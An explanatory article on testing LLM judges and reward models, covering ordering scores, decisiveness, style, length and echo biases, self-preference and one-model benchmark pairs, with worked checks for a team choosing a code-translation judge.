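For example, model P might beat model Q on 60% of items, while both beat model R at least as often. A judge that gets a random 20% of all comparisons wrong will still prefer P to Q on 56% of items, and with enough items it will rank all three models correctly. Another judge's only mistakes are to prefer Q to P on 15% of their items when P is better. It will prefer Q on 55% of those items and rank Q first. Only 5% of its comparisons across the three pairs are wrong, but its ranking is worse than the first judge's.

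Gera and colleagues looked for errors of this kind by comparing the win rates a judge gave each system with the win rates people gave it. They call the average difference the judge's bias towards that system. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. The judges were too harsh on GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the gold ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Some judges favoured systems built on the same model as themselves, but not consistently.

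An ordering test on Athene-70B and a slightly weaker system would have made most of the judges look better than they were.

### Decisive judges

Some judges prefer the stronger system more often than people do. Where people preferred it about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve with a single parameter, α, that maps human win rates to the judge's. When α is 1, the judge's win rates equal the human ones. When α is 2, a human win rate of 60% corresponds to 65% for the judge, and 80% corresponds to 90%.

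A judge's win rate for the stronger system is its ordering score with ties left out. A higher ordering score needn't mean closer agreement with people. If people prefer the stronger system on 80% of items, a judge that scores 80% could agree with them on every item, but one that scores 90% must disagree on at least 10%.

Judges may be more decisive than human voters for two reasons, and Gera and colleagues can't rule out either. The first is that the human votes may contain mistakes. If voters chose the worse answer on one item in eight, a true win rate of 90% would appear as 80%, and the decisive judge would be closer to the truth than the votes are. The second is that judges may recognise signs that an answer comes from a strong system and prefer it even when it is worse. Decisiveness varies a lot between judges even though they are all compared with the same human votes, which supports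 the second explanation.

The way ties are counted may also contribute. The most decisive judges used the five labels, which produce the most ties, and Gera and colleagues leave ties out of the win rate. A judge with 54 wins, 40 ties and 6 losses therefore has a win rate of 90%, but its ordering score is 74% when each tie counts as half a win.

More decisive judges tended to rank the systems better, with a correlation of 0.55, and the wider gaps they produce in win rates take fewer items to detect. Judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to rank them worse, with a correlation of −0.56. Decisiveness and this variation in bias were almost unrelated, so a high ordering score on one pair of models doesn't show that a judge treats other models fairly.

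### The statistics side by side

| Statistic | What it needs | As the models get further apart | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering score | Two models in a known order | Rises | A decisive judge can beat one that agrees more with people |
| t-test on the marks | Two models in a known order | Soon becomes significant for every judge | With enough items, a poor judge passes |
| τ between two models' marks | Two models that find the same items hard | Falls slightly in LaaJMeter | A judge that marks only the input can score 1 |
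| Squared correlation of gaps (PPSR) | Human marks for both outputs on each item | Doesn't change if the spread stays the same | It misses reversed marks and a constant preference for one model |
| Pairwise accuracy, or τ with a gold ranking | Several models and a gold ranking | Rises | Easy pairs inflate it, and pairs that people can't separate add noise |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Human and judge marks for several models | Approaches full credit for most judges | A judge that sees no differences still scores at least 50% |

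## How a judge can order models correctly for the wrong reasons

Stronger language models tend to differ from weaker ones in style as well as quality. Their outputs are often longer and more neatly formatted, with recognisable habits of phrasing. A judge can therefore pass an ordering test by preferring the style of strong models, without checking whether any particular output is right.

Testing at several distances may not expose such a judge. Suppose a judge ignores whether the Java works and picks the translation with the better comments. Its ordering score is then the share of blocks on which the stronger translator writes better comments, which is 60% when the models are 1 point apart, 69% at 2 points and 84% at 4 points. The earlier judge B, which does assess quality but with a noise of 3, scores 58%, 67% and 80% at the same distances. If style improves along with quality, the two judges'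 scores rise with distance in almost the same way.

### Ranking models without the answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether judges' preferences rank models in the same order as accuracy does. They used five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. They showed the judge, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of answers without the official solution and asked it to pick the one it was more confident was correct. They then turned these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

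| Benchmark | Content | Models | Kendall's τ | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | College-level questions | 12 | 0.88 | 6% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 27 | 0.85 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 13 | 0.85 | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 0.82 | 9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 0.56 | about 20% |

On every benchmark except SimpleQA, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9. Remeli and Hardt made the test slightly easier by leaving out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. But when they put 14 such models back into the GSM8K ranking, τ fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

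The judge could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself. It still put about 80% of the pairs of models in the right order when it compared their answers, but only about 62% when it marked each answer right or wrong separately.

### When both answers are right, or both wrong

In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose between them on correctness. Random choices in these cases would have carried no information about the models. But when Remeli and Hardt ranked the models from these comparisons alone, τ was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct. Some of this may be legitimate, since one of two wrong answers can contain better reasoning.

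Another cause was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps going after its final answer, repeating itself or making up further questions and answers. They found echo in 65% of answers on BIG-Bench Hard, with rates ranging from zero for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Because less accurate models echo more, a judge that marks down echo will usually favour the more accurate model.

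To find out whether echo itself changed the verdicts, they took 500 pairs of answers that were free of echo and equally correct. They then added three repetitions of the question and answer to the end of one answer and asked OpenAI's o3 to choose:

| Version | o3 chose answer A |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

Only the echo differed between versions, so it caused the change. On 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, moving the echo from B to A lowered A's share by only 7 points, compared with 52 points in the table. The 95% interval for the 7-point drop runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 6, so the echo may still have had a moderate influence on these pairs.

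### Good news for rankings, bad news for tests of judges

Remeli and Hardt conclude that biases can distort the size of a model's lead but affect the ranking much less. Refitting the rankings to correct for length, headings, bold text, lists and answers from the judge's own family of models changed them little. There is also good evidence that the judge was detecting correctness. When they kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, the share of models in the wrong order roughly halved on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

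People who only want a ranking may not care whether the judge prefers accurate models for their accuracy or for their tidiness, as long as the more accurate models are also tidier. That might no longer hold if a developer trained a model to win comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt did not test. Their results also cover only questions with definite answers.

The reason a judge orders models correctly matters much more to a team testing that judge. Suppose that out of 100 items, only the stronger model is right on 30, only the weaker model is right on 10, and the two models' answers are equally good on the other 60.

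- Judge F always recognises the correct answer when there is only one, and tosses a coin otherwise. It puts the stronger model first on 30 + 30 = 60 items.
- Judge G can't recognise a correct answer. It picks the tidier one, which comes from the stronger model on 70 items.

G's ordering score is 70% and F's is 60%, so the test favours the judge that can't do the job.

### Drawing both outputs from one model

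One remedy is to have the same model write both the better and the worse output. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models in *RM-Bench*. They argue that earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the stronger model's style.

GPT-4o wrote nearly all of RM-Bench's answers. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, then used known solutions and unit tests to pick one right answer and one wrong one. For general questions, they had GPT-4o put factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. The main exception is a set of harmful answers, which came from an uncensored Llama model.

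Small errors can change a reward model's score less than a few extra words do. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding another clause to the wrong sentence raised the reward to 4.66.

To measure this effect, they had GPT-4o rewrite the answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. A coin toss would score 50% in each column:

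| Reward model | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, but it scored below chance when the right answer was written in a plainer style than the wrong one. On those comparisons, it scored 28% on maths and 31% on code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the right answer was plainer.

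An ordering test that compares a strong model's polished outputs with a weak model's plain ones is like the first column, where Skywork beats SOLAR by about 31 points. Skywork leads by 7 points when the styles are matched.

An ordering test can even penalise an improvement. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reduced a reward model's style bias by reweighting its training examples. The reward model's score rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong answer had the richer style, and hardly changed when the styles matched (70.6% before, 69.1% after). It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the right answer had the richer style. A team that saw only the last result would think the reward model had got much worse.

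In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o to write both answers. They built 350 pairs from hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They relied on one model's style being fairly consistent, rather than rewriting the answers to match. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o judged 51% of its own pairs correctly. The best judge they tested, o3-mini, reached 81%.

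Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as no better than guessing, which is a little harsh. They counted a verdict as wrong if it flipped when the order of the answers changed, and guessing scores only 25% under that rule.

Newer judges do far better on both benchmarks. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judge list the differences between two answers, write criteria for that particular pair and compare the answers on each criterion. The method reached 93.0% on RM-Bench with one judge model and 93.3% on JudgeBench with another. The RM-Bench figure is an average over three style conditions, so even if the judge was perfect in the other two, it must have scored at least 79% when the wrong answer had the richer style. Some current judges can therefore resist the length and Markdown cues that RM-Bench varies, though a stronger model may have other habits that a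 judge recognises.

### What one-model pairs can't test

When one model writes both outputs, any general preference for that model cancels out, so the test can't show whether a judge favours one model over another, the way many judges in JuStRank favoured Athene-70B. A judge could do very well on JudgeBench and still rank one of the bank's translators too high. One-model pairs test whether a judge can find the better output, but a team comparing translators still has to test the judge on outputs from different translators.

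These pairs are also unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Tan and colleagues built a second set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer:

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

All five judges did worse on the second set, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly 20 points and dropped from first place to third. Tan and colleagues expected this, because a model that can't reliably answer a question will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A team should generate the responses with a model that isn't one of its candidate judges.

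### Longer outputs

Length is a harder cue to deal with than formatting, because a longer output may really contain more of what the reader wants. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked 105 computer science researchers to compare research proposals written by AI systems, without saying which system wrote which. They then looked at pairs of systems with similar ratings and counted how often people and language-model judges chose the longer proposal:

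| Criterion | Researchers | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

The researchers also tended to prefer longer proposals, most of all on specificity, where they were looking for concrete technical detail, so choosing the longer proposal isn't necessarily a mistake. The judges preferred longer proposals more strongly than the researchers did on novelty and significance, but less strongly on feasibility. No single correction for length would therefore make them agree with the researchers on every criterion.

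Chen and colleagues also adjusted the researchers' rankings of systems for length. The adjusted rankings had correlations of only 0.75 to 0.88 with the originals, so length affected these rankings more than style affected Remeli and Hardt's. Presentation may matter more when there is no correct answer. But the adjustment may also penalize systems whose proposals were longer because they were more complete.

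Reward models can pick up a preference for length from their training data. Wang and colleagues cite research on open preference datasets in which the preferred answer was longer 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

### Judges that mark their own outputs

A judge that ranks its own outputs first may be biased, or its outputs may be the best. One way to tell is to check how far ahead other judges place those outputs.

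*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service. Three AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max, scored every result from 0 to 10. The first two were also among the nine models tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own work about 2.9 points above the average for the other eight models. The other two judges also scored it about 2.0 points above that average, so most of its apparent self-preference matches their scores. Brueckner and colleagues count only the excess, 0.83 points, as self-preference. For Grok 4.5, the excess was only 0.11 points.

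Even the excess may not all be bias. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of the nine, while the other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues say they can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a related model's output or simply rated its quality differently. They removed the models' names from everything the judges saw, but the models' writing styles remained.

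An excess of this size can determine which model ranks first when the scores are close. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Those two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, and it also came first when the three judges' scores were averaged.

Self-preference raises a judge's score on an ordering test if the judge's own model is the stronger of the pair and lowers it if that model is the weaker. The bank team should therefore avoid translators built on the same model family as either candidate judge.

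### The right order at the wrong level

The three judges in K-Bench ranked the nine models in almost the same order. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.955. Part of this agreement comes from how far apart the models were, with average marks from below 4 to just above 8.

The judges agreed much less about how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol's marks averaged 5.37, Grok 4.5's 6.24 and Qwen3.8 Max's 6.38. The marking instructions defined 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Two of the nine models reached that level on average in Grok 4.5's and Qwen3.8 Max's marks, but none did in GPT-5.6 Sol's. No person marked the results, so we can't tell which judge was closest to a scientist's standard.

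An ordering test can't detect this kind of disagreement, because a constant bias shifts the scores of both outputs for an item equally. In the earlier ten-item example, a judge that gave every translation one point less than the expert would get an ordering score of 70%, the same as the expert. But if the pass mark were 5, the expert would pass 13 of the 20 translations and the judge would pass only 7.

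Remeli and Hardt report a more extreme case. When Gemma 3 27B marked SimpleQA answers one at a time, it called 91% of the attempted answers correct, although even the best model was right on only 54% of those it attempted. But it rejected 8% to 22% of answers from each of the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% from each of the three most accurate. That difference was enough to rank the models fairly well, with a τ of 0.67, even though the judge was almost useless for deciding whether an answer was right.

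A quirk like this can also make a judge's ranking worse. On the same task, Phi-4 marked most "I don't know" replies as wrong answers. This pushed cautious models down the ranking, and Phi-4's τ was −0.48.

A team that wants a pass mark therefore needs some labels. An expert can label translations that the judge scored just above and just below the proposed pass mark as acceptable or unacceptable. The team can then see how many bad translations would pass and how many good ones would fail.

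### Checks for the bank team

**Compare the judge with length alone.** This costs nothing, because the team already has the outputs and the verdicts. Suppose the stronger translator's output is longer on 140 of the 200 blocks. A rule that always picks the longer output would score 70%. Judge A's 78% beats that and judge B's 69% doesn't, but splitting the items by length could give a different picture:

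| Stronger model's output is | Blocks | A puts it first | B puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 140 | 130 (93%) | 98 (70%) |
| Shorter | 60 | 26 (43%) | 40 (67%) |
| All | 200 | 156 (78%) | 138 (69%) |

With these numbers, A does no better than chance when the stronger model's output is shorter, while B does about equally well either way. B might be the better judge despite its lower ordering score. But a translation may be short because it leaves something out, and then A would be right to mark it down. The team needs further checks to decide between these explanations.

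To test whether presentation affects the judges' scores, the team can run both translations through the same code formatter, remove the comments and ask the judges again. For summaries and other prose, it can have a language model rewrite both outputs in one style, as Liu and colleagues did, and then check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any errors. If a judge's score drops, presentation was contributing to it. Not all of that contribution is bias, because good comments and idiomatic code are part of what the bank wants.

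In the reversed-style test, the team adds comments and neat formatting to the weaker translator's output and strips them from the stronger one's. If judge A scores 72% with matched styles and 50% with reversed styles, presentation must have changed its verdict on at least 22% of the blocks.

A team can use known reversals, the blocks where the weaker model did better, to catch a judge that simply recognises the stronger model, because that judge will fail on them. In the earlier example of 60 blocks with automated tests, only the stronger translator passed on 20 and only the weaker one passed on 5. A judge that always preferred the stronger translator would be right on 20 of those 25, or 80%. If the team scores the two groups separately, the same judge gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which average to 50%.

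Five reversals are too few for a reliable measurement, and at that rate the team would need to test about 360 blocks to find 30. It can create more by taking blocks that both translators pass and inserting an error into the stronger model's translation. The faulty translation keeps the stronger model's style, so a judge that relies on style will still prefer it.

The blocks where both translators pass are also useful without alteration. If judge A prefers the stronger translator on 75% of these blocks and on 78% of the blocks where only the stronger translator passes, then whether the code works has little effect on judge A's verdicts.
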